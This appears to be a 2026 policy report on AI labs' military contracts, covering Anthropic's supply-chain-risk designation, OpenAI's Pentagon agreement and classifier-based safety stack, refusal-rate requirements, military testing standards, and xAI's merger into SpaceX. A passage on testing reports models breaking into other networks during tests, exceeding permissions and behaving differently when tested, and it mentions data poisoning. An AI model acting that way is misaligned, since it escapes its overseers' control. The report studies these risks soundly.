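Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could use another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could insist on its "any lawful use" clause. The dispute was over what the government may do to a company that refuses. The Pentagon claimed that ordinary purchasing powers would not have been enough, because Anthropic could return as a subcontractor inside another company's product. Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. Those rules make an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might cover the ordinary version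 of Claude, so the Pentagon's worry had some basis. But an integrator that had accepted the clause could hardly have supplied a model whose license forbade some lawful uses.

Lockheed, the obvious comparison, does not tell the Army which missiles a Patriot battery may shoot down. The Army owns the interceptors, and Lockheed has no contractual right to be consulted before anyone fires one.

Unlike the buyer of an interceptor, a software buyer usually gets a license instead of ownership, and commercial licenses often limit use. Federal purchasing rules direct agencies to accept a vendor's customary software license unless it conflicts with federal law or the agency's needs. Anthropic's limits were therefore an ordinary kind of license term, though they covered an unusually important subject. The same rules allowed the Pentagon to reject them as unsuited to its needs.

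A lab may also have more power over the military than Lockheed does because it keeps changing its model. The difference is smaller on the Pentagon's networks, where the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks and decides whether to install it. The Air Force also depends on Lockheed for updates to the F-35's software.

The comparison favors the Pentagon's concern on testing. Engineers can check a seeker against its specification, but nobody can read a language model's parameters and confirm that it has no hidden behavior, and a test finds only the behavior its prompts trigger. This is a good reason to be careful about who trains a military model, but it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other model.

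Makers of military equipment do set limits on its use based on what it can safely do. An aircraft's manufacturer, for example, is the best source for its maximum speed and load. Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons resembles such a limit because it was a claim about reliability, but a pilot may exceed an aircraft's limits in an emergency without breaching a contract. The surveillance limit has no real equivalent in a missile's manual. It was mostly a judgment about what the government should be allowed to do, so the Pentagon's argument about elected officials is stronger there.

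Anthropic's "veto" was weak in practice because the company could neither see nor block what the military did with Claude. If it had learned of a breach, it could have sued or withheld the next model, but withholding a model became a weaker threat as the Pentagon brought in other labs.

### Employees and competitors

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the break. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safety measures OpenAI had reportedly negotiated "safety theater". He also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. The Information, a technology news site, published the memo on March 4. The government later cited it in court as evidence that Anthropic was untrustworthy, but Hegseth had signed the designation a day before the memo became public.

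Some employees of rival companies supported Anthropic in court. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies argued in a brief that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI among the people who understand it best. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in Washington on March 13, "in their personal capacities". Neither company had filed anything in that court by April 20.

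The D.C. Circuit's docket also lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians and four technology trade associations. The trade associations worried that the government could designate any of their members a supply-chain risk without prior findings or a hearing.

Despite this support, the labs did not take a common position. Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors never raised such concerns, and by May Google and SpaceX had signed their agreements for classified networks. A lab that refused a term could expect a competitor to take the work. Lockheed's customers have far fewer alternatives, so a prime contractor may have more bargaining power than a lab in this respect.

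### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic's direct loss was the Pentagon's business. The Clearinghouse says the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place. Either way, by October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude. Anthropic could absorb this loss because less than 1% of its revenue comes from government agencies.

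Hegseth's ban on dealing with military contractors threatened much more. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion would be about 6% of its revenue for the twelve months to September. Anthropic made the estimate for a lawsuit in which a larger loss helped its case, but the government did not rebut it. Many ordinary customers also sell to the military, and some of them would have dropped Claude to protect those sales.

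Some companies reacted before any court could intervene. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The trade associations reported that contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some members did not know how to treat work Claude had already helped produce.

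Lin's injunction stopped most of this in March but left the section 4713 designation in force. Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly that spring and summer, so the narrower ban, limited to Pentagon work, appears to have done little damage to the company as a whole.

The designation is more of a burden for contractors. Those whose contracts include the 2018 act's standard clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. A company that builds radars for the Navy might have to stop the team that writes the radars' software from using Claude. Whether the company could keep using Claude for payroll would depend on the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Some contractors will probably find it simpler to use another model everywhere.

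Anthropic could refuse the clause because it had so many other customers, whereas Lockheed could not have survived the same order for long. The Pentagon got Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions, which is the sort of influence a buyer has over a prime contractor. It used every threat available to remove the last two, but Anthropic kept them.

On February 27 the General Services Administration (GSA) removed Claude from its AI platform and announced that it stood with the president, but the civilian side of the government soon returned to Anthropic. News reports in April said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. In September Trump had Amodei to dinner. Business Today reported that Anthropic and the GSA announced a new sales agreement on October 27, eight months after the ban.

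The agreement gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude, and they pay for what they use. It replaces an offer of $1 per user. Anthropic says that about 500 government organizations now use Claude and that weekly users of its government version have increased eightfold since February, but nobody has independently verified these figures.

Anthropic estimates that the discount could save the government $1 billion. At a 40% discount, that implies agencies would pay $1.5 billion for purchases with a list price of $2.5 billion. The $1.5 billion would be seven and a half times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement Anthropic lost. However, the estimate has no stated period, and the discount agreement does not commit any agency to a minimum purchase.

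## OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

On February 27, 2026, the day Hegseth excluded Anthropic, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had contacted Under Secretary Michael a day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and the two sides had a framework within 24 hours, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

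OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a blog post of February 28, the company rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It expects to enforce these limits in four ways:

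- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI does not install them on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone.
- OpenAI runs the safety stack and can update it. The stack includes classifiers, smaller models that monitor the main model and can block it.
- Engineers with security clearances help the military use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".
- The contract restricts certain uses, and OpenAI can terminate it if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

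### What the clauses add to existing law

OpenAI published the clauses it considered relevant, but not the whole contract. They are narrower than the limits the company announced.

| OpenAI's stated limit | What the published clauses prohibit | More than existing law? |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Hardly, apart from a testing duty that cites a dated policy |
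| No high-stakes automated decisions | Decisions for which the same authorities already require a person's approval | No |
| No mass domestic surveillance, as of February 27 | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with a list of existing laws | No |
| The same limit, as of March 2 | Deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies | Probably yes |

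The clause on weapons depends on what Pentagon policy requires. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, calls this phrase a centerpiece of the American position in talks at the United Nations. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander who releases a weapon that picks its own targets within a set area may have exercised enough judgment. The clause may therefore rule out very little, and the Pentagon could narrow it further by changing its policy.

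OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording supports this best on testing, where it cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023, and requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous systems before deployment. If Hegseth replaced the directive, the contract would arguably still require that testing. The other references don't specify a version. "Applicable law" and "Department policy" normally mean whatever is in force at the time, and the years attached to the surveillance statutes, 1947 and 1978, are only when Congress passed them. An unpublished clause might fix the versions of these too.

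The original surveillance wording drew the most criticism, since the law already lets agencies buy and analyze Americans' personal data. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, quotes Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, as saying that every intelligence scandal of the past 30 years came with a legal memo declaring it compliant. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that words like "unconstrained" give leaders discretion and are not a complete ban.

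On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to the agreement. They bar anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon "understands" this to cover deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. This is the only published limit on use that clearly seems stricter than the law. The mention of purchased data would have no purpose if the limit permitted whatever the law permits, though a government lawyer could argue for that reading because the limit opens with "Consistent with applicable laws." The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap, because the ban probably doesn't cover Americans whose messages turn up in intelligence collected abroad.

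OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. That would be a real restriction, but OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" it, and it does not appear in the two added sentences. Combatant commands also have their own intelligence analysts, who do not work for those agencies.

OpenAI renegotiated because customers and employees objected. Some users canceled their accounts, and Glover reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent in the days after the announcement. Employees questioned the deal in public. Altman admitted that the rollout had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned on March 7. The Decoder reported that Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, supported the new wording but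 said that people should not have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies. Unlike Lockheed, OpenAI has civilian customers who can push it to reopen a military contract within three days, so it is still some way from depending on one buyer.

### How OpenAI would enforce its limits

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that critics were focusing too much on the contract's clauses. She said that technical controls are often more reliable than contract terms, and that the Pentagon had not asked OpenAI to change how its models behave. By her account, officials told the company it could build the model and refuse whatever it liked, as long as it did not try to govern their operations through a usage policy.

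If OpenAI does run its own classifiers, it has the power to block requests, which Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. The California court found that Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything. Although thezvi wrote that classifiers could refuse requests to Claude Gov outright, the court relied on undisputed facts.

A classifier can usually identify the subject of a request but often can't determine whether it is lawful. If an officer asks for a summary of where 40 people went last month, the prompt may look the same whether they are foreign soldiers or Americans whose phone data the military bought. OpenAI's engineers with security clearances could ask where the data came from, but they might not be allowed to tell the company's management.

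In letters released by Senator Warner's office (2026), six senators raised this problem on March 25 with Altman and the heads of Amazon Web Services and xAI. They asked whether cleared engineers had a way to warn uncleared executives about misuse, whether the contract restricted what the company could tell Congress, and whether anyone had trained or tested the models for autonomous warfare or bulk surveillance. The senators wrote that until Congress sets binding rules, it is reasonable for companies to make sure their products have suitable controls.

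The cloud-only rule makes it hard for ChatGPT to steer a drone in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone's radio link may fail, but does not stop the model from helping to choose what the drone attacks. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. An unnamed source told The Verge that much of the work leading up to a strike, such as identifying and tracking a target, already runs in the cloud, and that mass surveillance could hardly run anywhere else. The Maven Smart System supports the source's first point, since Claude helped with targeting in that system from computers on a classified network.

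OpenAI's last resort is to terminate the contract. It would lose little income, but if it withdrew its model during a war, it could reasonably fear being designated a supply-chain risk, as Anthropic was. The D.C. Circuit has since upheld Anthropic's designation.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Mulligan's account is hard to reconcile with the disputed amendment, numbered P00003, that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. The amendment lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables and defines these models as ones that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't specify the use cases or the requests that the models should stop refusing.

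OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company had never agreed to this language and had rejected it in what appeared to be a Pentagon draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but later said that it was not final and that the correct one would follow at some point. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, promised to explain how the Pentagon came to release a draft, but then stopped responding.

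A separate paper with signatures from both sides indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 on February 6, but it does not settle the matter because a draft and a final text can have the same number. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract, which would also be true if OpenAI had accepted it in February and a later version had replaced it.

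There is no proof that OpenAI accepted the wording. But even OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it, so Mulligan can have been right only about the Pentagon's final position. The February 27 agreement keeps the heading about refining mission models, but all the text below it is redacted. OpenAI may therefore be adapting models for the military on terms that outsiders cannot check.

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also describe a model that refuses less often because it is better at recognizing legitimate military work, as Anthropic claimed for Claude Gov.

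### One refusal, two results

Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a model a list of nine enemy fuel depots and asks which to strike first to slow an advancing brigade, and the model replies that it can't help plan an attack. The consumer version of ChatGPT gives a similar answer when asked to rank targets for a drone strike.

The lab and the military score this refusal differently because they have different users in mind, and each is right about its own. The lab counts it as a success in its safety test because the public model cannot verify whether a user is an officer or a member of a militia. The military counts it as a failure to complete the task because the analyst has a clearance, the depots are lawful targets, and an officer will make the decision.

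A single refusal rate is a poor contract requirement because it counts refusals of lawful and unlawful requests alike. A test might contain 100 lawful requests like this one and 100 unlawful ones, such as planning a strike on a hospital that only treats patients. A model that refuses nothing would have a refusal rate of 0%, while a model that refuses only the 100 unlawful requests would have a rate of 50%. A requirement for "minimal refusal rates" would favor the first model, which would help plan the hospital strike.

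A better requirement would limit both how many lawful requests the model refuses and how many unlawful requests it helps with. Someone would still have to decide which requests are lawful, and under an "all lawful purposes" clause the Pentagon decides first. Some refusals also have nothing to do with law. The model may decline to rank a list of depots because the list lacks the necessary information, and a tester who counts that as a failure encourages the lab to train a model that guesses.

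### What the military requires before it fields AI

The Pentagon has a long-established process for testing weapons, and parts of it would apply to AI:

1. **Verification and validation.** Engineers check that a system meets its specification (verification) and that it does what its users need (validation).
2. **Developmental testing.** Testers run the system under controlled conditions to find faults while the maker can still fix them.
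3. **Operational testing.** Ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, often against people playing the enemy. For major programs, the law keeps the contractor's employees out of the test, except in jobs they would do in combat.
4. **System safety.** Under the military standard MIL-STD-882E, engineers list possible accidents and rate each by severity and probability. An official must formally accept any risk that remains, and higher risks need a more senior official.

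The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies the first three steps to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense found that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to make this review easier to follow, without imposing major new limits. It is uncertain whether the review has much effect. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review, and an official at a January 2023 briefing would not say whether any had since.

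DoD Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A language model that drafts a list of targets for an officer is not obviously a weapon, so the Pentagon could field it without the testing the directive requires. OpenAI's contract refers to "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" without the word "weapon", so the company might argue that the duty to test also covers AI agents. The Pentagon could answer that the sentence begins with "Per DoD Directive 3000.09" and therefore requires testing only where the directive does.

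It is also hard to show that a language model meets a numerical safety target. The examples in MIL-STD-882E class an accident as "improbable" if its chance over the life of an item is below one in a million. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a common statistical rule lets testers be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To demonstrate a rate below one in a million per request, they would need about three million flawless answers to prompts that resemble real use. A new version of the model may behave differently, so they would have to repeat much of the work after every update.

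### What changed in 2026

In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for new models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release. Running three million trials in 30 days would mean 100,000 a day. Computers can send that many prompts, but checking the answers is much harder when the correct one depends on military judgment.

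Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing, certification and authorizations to operate among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and told Michael to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive the law on operational testing of major programs. It could in principle waive parts of Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882E, which are not statutes, although Hegseth did not mention either.

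*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that it turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. The six senators likewise criticized the strategy's "clear disregard" for legal oversight and meaningful testing. The strategy does provide for operators to try out AI in the field and report back within days, as Hegseth wanted, which could expose some faults sooner than a formal test years later. But he asked for measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, none of which would count harmful answers.

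In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law three weeks before the strategy, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, and a steering committee to consider the most advanced systems. Under the act for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. Congress would therefore learn if the Pentagon weakened the directive, but these provisions would not prevent it from doing so.

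The contract language that followed dealt with political bias. On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy, issued three templates for buying language models (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The templates carry out President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. One helps officials choose what to ask a vendor, another lists what vendors need to submit, and the third provides contract clauses. Compliance is mandatory, but officials may adapt the wording to the purchase.

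A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may break these principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The Pentagon can treat a failure to correct the problem as a breach of a material term. Depending on the risk, officials may also ask how the vendor trained and evaluated the model and what safeguards and content moderation it uses. Those disclosures could matter more for safety than the rules on bias, because they would let the Pentagon examine the safety stack.

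Neutrality is hard to test. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and that it may deter smaller contractors. The General Services Administration backed away from similar language. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government*, its March draft demanded "unbiased" models and would have barred vendors from refusing requests on the basis of their own policies. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final clause, effective the day before Tenaglia's memo, mostly drops the word "unbiased" and asks for "reasonable efforts" to answer factually. The clause also lets the government test a model for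 safety and suspend it at any time.

The templates may not apply to OpenAI's classified work. They implement the White House budget office (OMB) memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which exempts national security systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* says that the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles to such systems where practicable, and that it is unclear what the Pentagon will do.

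### Whether military testing would make the labs safer

Labs mostly test their own models and decide for themselves what result is good enough. A military program would bring in testers from outside the company, opponents who try to make the system fail, and an official who must formally accept the remaining risk. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wants the labs to share their internal results and the government to run its own tests. In *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a DefenseScoop article on the 2025 prototype agreements, he said that anyone who uses these models for operations first needs the confidence this would provide. He also noted that the government could do far more with a model's parameters than with access alone. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does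 not share its models' parameters.

Khlaaf, who also wants independent assessments, told DefenseScoop that commercial models would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military systems. As an example of what can go wrong, she cited xAI's Grok, which began praising Hitler in July 2025 after the company changed its standing instructions. The episode is a good reason to retest models after every update, however small.

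In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, argue that the labs are weakening military standards. Defense and nuclear engineers spent decades agreeing on how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West write that the labs have replaced these engineers' methods with ill-defined alternatives, and cite an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify adopting AI faster. They call this "safety revisionism". They argue that requiring a lab to meet the old standards would make it safer, but warn that the Pentagon may accept the labs' standards instead.

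The paper is persuasive about the lack of agreed thresholds, but less so when it treats the labs' concern with extreme risks mainly as a distraction. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf herself has cited these incidents as a reason to doubt the labs' fitness to design safeguards. Researchers call it an early sign of loss of control when a model exceeds its authority in this way, and traditional system safety engineers have little experience with it. They list the ways a part can fail but rarely have to ask whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

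Military testers look for some loss of control, since Directive 3000.09 is meant to reduce the chance that a weapon attacks something its operator did not intend. But an operational test mainly establishes whether troops can complete their mission. An agent asked to find a ship's location would pass a test that checks only the location, even if it got the answer from a database it had no permission to use. A lab that trained its next model to do well on such tests could make it less likely to refuse requests and more likely to exceed its permissions.

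The benefit therefore depends on who writes the requirement and whether anyone has time to test against it. According to Khlaaf, the Pentagon cut the staff of its independent testing office by half in 2025. If OpenAI keeps the control it claims over its safety stack, it can refuse to lower its safeguards for a better test score. That would be harder under a production contract that paid for mission performance, particularly if a competitor's model refused fewer requests.

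## xAI as part of SpaceX

On February 2, 2026, the rocket and satellite company SpaceX acquired xAI, the lab that trains the Grok models. Elon Musk controlled both companies. The acquisition made xAI part of an established defense contractor, rather than a lab that slowly turned into one as in the forecast.

### How xAI joined SpaceX

The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). xAI had bought the social network X the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes the combined business as burdened with billions of dollars of debt, earning little, and getting much of its revenue from Musk's other companies.

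SpaceX gives a more ambitious reason for the merger in its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), though neither reason has much to do with the Pentagon. The company wants to put AI data centers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant, and expects to launch the first as early as 2028.

xAI is now a subsidiary in SpaceX's AI segment, which also includes X and the company's data centers. The prospectus reports results for 2025 as if the companies had already merged:

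| Segment | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (rockets and spacecraft) | $4.1 billion | Loss of $0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink satellite internet) | $11.4 billion | Profit of $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI (Grok, X and data centers) | $3.2 billion | Loss of $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

The AI segment accounted for 61% of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. Starlink's profits did not cover the AI segment's losses.

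### Why SpaceX counts as a prime

SpaceX calls itself the US government's primary launch provider. In 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the National Security Space Launch program, which puts military and spy satellites into orbit. It also flew all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station.

Its other main military business is Starshield, a secure satellite network for the US government, based on Starlink technology. Starshield's military functions include target tracking, reconnaissance and early missile warning, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). Missile defense needs both warning and tracking.

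Federal agencies provided roughly $3.7 billion of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, or about one-fifth. That includes civilian agencies such as NASA, so the Pentagon's share is smaller. Washington Technology notes that the government share would probably be higher without xAI and X. If those two businesses had earned nothing from the government, about 24% of the remaining company's revenue would have come from government work.

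The rules SpaceX describes to investors closely resemble Lockheed's, from audits and termination at the government's convenience to facility clearances for classified work.

### What is not prime-like

SpaceX does most of its launch work at fixed prices, and Lockheed also has many fixed-price production contracts. The two companies differ more clearly in how they pay for development. In 2025 SpaceX's Space segment funded $3 billion of research and development on Starship, its next rocket, whereas Lockheed often develops new weapons under cost-plus contracts, in which the government reimburses its costs and adds a fee.

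SpaceX also has many other uses for its rockets, whereas Lockheed has no use of its own for the interceptors it makes for the Army. The 16 national security and space station missions were about a tenth of SpaceX's 170 launches in 2025. SpaceX warns investors that, to build its orbital data centers, it may "prioritize our own launch payloads" over additional government contracts.

The government's share of SpaceX's revenue falls between its share at RTX and its share at cloud companies such as Microsoft, and it may soon fall. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power in SpaceX's data centers for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. The full rate is $15 billion a year, about four times SpaceX's 2025 revenue from all federal agencies. Adding it to SpaceX's total 2025 revenue would reduce the government's share from 20% to about 11%. This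 income is far from certain, because either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

Hegseth's original order against Anthropic would have barred this deal because SpaceX is a military contractor. The March injunction against the order removed that obstacle to what may be SpaceX's most valuable customer contract.

### How Grok reached the military

xAI had begun selling to the Pentagon before the merger, with its prototype agreement of July 2025 and a December agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil. In January, Hegseth chose SpaceX's Texas headquarters to announce that Grok would run on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. The Space Force had awarded SpaceX a $739 million contract days earlier, as IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* reports. The timing shows how close the two businesses already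 were in the Pentagon's eyes, but it is not evidence that one deal depended on the other.

Three weeks after the merger, a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*, citing Axios, reports that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard. xAI therefore agreed to the disputed clause before OpenAI signed its own agreement on February 27.

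When the Pentagon announced further agreements for classified networks on May 1, it listed SpaceX, not xAI. The product's name also changed. SpaceX's June prospectus still called the government offering "xAI Gov", but when it launched on GenAI.mil on August 31, the Pentagon called it "Starshield AI's Grok for Government", using the brand of SpaceX's military satellites. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) describes even the 2025 agreement as a contract with Starshield AI.

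There is little public evidence that the military uses Grok for weapons-related work. According to Axios, weapons development and battlefield operations happen on the classified systems, but permission to run Grok there does not show how the military uses it. Under Secretary Michael's remark about Grok's speed in Maven implies that the model runs there, but he did not say whether it helps choose targets.

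### What common ownership changes

SpaceX tells investors that its government relationships and its record as a large contractor are a "structural advantage" in selling AI to governments. It already employs people who know the procurement rules and the officials who make purchases. Anthropic relied on Palantir for much of this expertise and access, while xAI can get it from its parent company without giving an outside integrator control of the customer relationship.

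Security clearances are harder to share than sales staff because the government clears each legal entity separately. SpaceX's clearance does not automatically cover a subsidiary. But a subsidiary's parent must normally also be cleared or formally excluded from the classified work, and SpaceX has already dealt with these requirements. SpaceX can also assign cleared engineers to Grok.

SpaceX could also sell satellites and models together, for example by offering Starshield customers Grok to summarize what the satellites detect. It has announced no such product for the military. A bundle would make the model harder to replace, because the Pentagon would have to separate it from the satellite service. It would also make prices harder to compare, and could shut out a lab that has a better model but no satellites. SpaceX acknowledges that its lead in launches could bring closer scrutiny under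 competition law.

The Pentagon would also find it harder to punish xAI than Anthropic. The Pentagon replaced Claude in under a year, but it has no comparable substitute for SpaceX, which flew 11 of its 12 largest launches. It could exclude Grok and keep buying launches, but it would then be in a dispute with a supplier it badly needs. SpaceX also has reason to avoid a dispute, because it has billions of dollars of government revenue to lose. Before the merger, a dispute over Grok put at risk an agreement worth at most $200 million.

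Several of SpaceX's interests now conflict:

- **Anthropic as rival and customer.** Grok gains military work when the Pentagon excludes Claude, but SpaceX loses if the exclusion damages Anthropic's ability to pay its rent.
- **Computing power.** SpaceX says that it has enough for both Grok and its tenants. If it runs short, it will have to choose between a government product and a customer that pays $1.25 billion a month.
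- **Liability for each other's conduct.** In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not then own. A scandal over Grok could now reach the satellite business more easily.
- **Foreign sales.** SpaceX warns that its defense work may make foreign governments and consumers see it as an arm of the US military. Grok now shares that problem.

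Musk's politics add to the risk. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) argues that his outside entanglements, including his role in the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort DOGE and the quarrel in Brazil, could threaten the company's government business. SpaceX tells investors that its relations with agencies may depend on which party holds the presidency or Congress.

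### Whether xAI's safety policy can bind SpaceX

A lab's safety policy is mostly a set of internal rules. xAI's managers can apply their policy to Grok, but SpaceX can overrule them, and Musk can outvote SpaceX's other shareholders. In its prospectus, SpaceX projected that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. It also said it would use the exemptions from some governance rules that Nasdaq gives companies with a controlling shareholder.

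California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which SpaceX lists among the laws that affect its AI business, adds a limited constraint. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but they may change the framework if they publish the new version with their reasons. The act also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it does little to limit what the military does with a model.

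A contract could bind SpaceX more firmly, but xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Starshield's engineers would also need no outside agreement to build Grok into a military satellite system, because one part of SpaceX would be supplying another. By contrast, Anthropic, an independent lab, supplied Claude to Palantir under a usage policy.

The merger is not responsible for all of this. Musk controlled xAI before SpaceX bought it, so the lab did not lose an independent owner. OpenAI, which has no defense contractor as a parent, also accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause, so xAI's acceptance is weak evidence that ownership affected its terms. The merger did give xAI more to lose from a future refusal, but no public dispute has yet tested whether xAI would refuse.

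### Concerns in Congress

In September 2025, two months after Grok praised Hitler, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Hegseth about the Pentagon's agreement with xAI. The six senators who wrote to Altman in March 2026 also sent the head of xAI their questions about autonomous warfare, surveillance and the reporting of misuse.

The Pentagon still signed the GenAI.mil agreement three months after Warren's letter and put Grok on the site five months after the senators' questions. The site's approval for sensitive data does not resolve those questions, because it covers the system's security, not the accuracy of the model's answers.

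SpaceX has been more forthcoming with investors. It warns in its prospectus that its AI may "hallucinate" or contain errors that are hard to detect, and that critics have alleged that Grok is susceptible to "data poisoning", in which someone plants false material for a model to learn from. Such warnings are standard for AI companies, but SpaceX also says that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry a heightened risk of explicit or deceptive content. Regulators in several countries are investigating allegations that people used SpaceX's AI products to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and of children.

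The military version doesn't have to include these modes, and a model that makes offensive images may still summarize a supply report accurately. But the episodes raise doubts about how carefully xAI tests its products before release, which matters to a military customer that wants new models within 30 days.

### Buying a lab instead of becoming a contractor

xAI became part of a defense prime contractor by merging with SpaceX, which was already a prime because of its rockets and satellites. The merger gave xAI a parent with cleared facilities, audited contracts and a role the Pentagon cannot easily give to another company. The government did not have to buy much of Grok for this to happen. xAI therefore skipped most of the steps in the usual forecast, in which a lab wins larger contracts, adapts its research to them and gradually comes to depend on the Pentagon.

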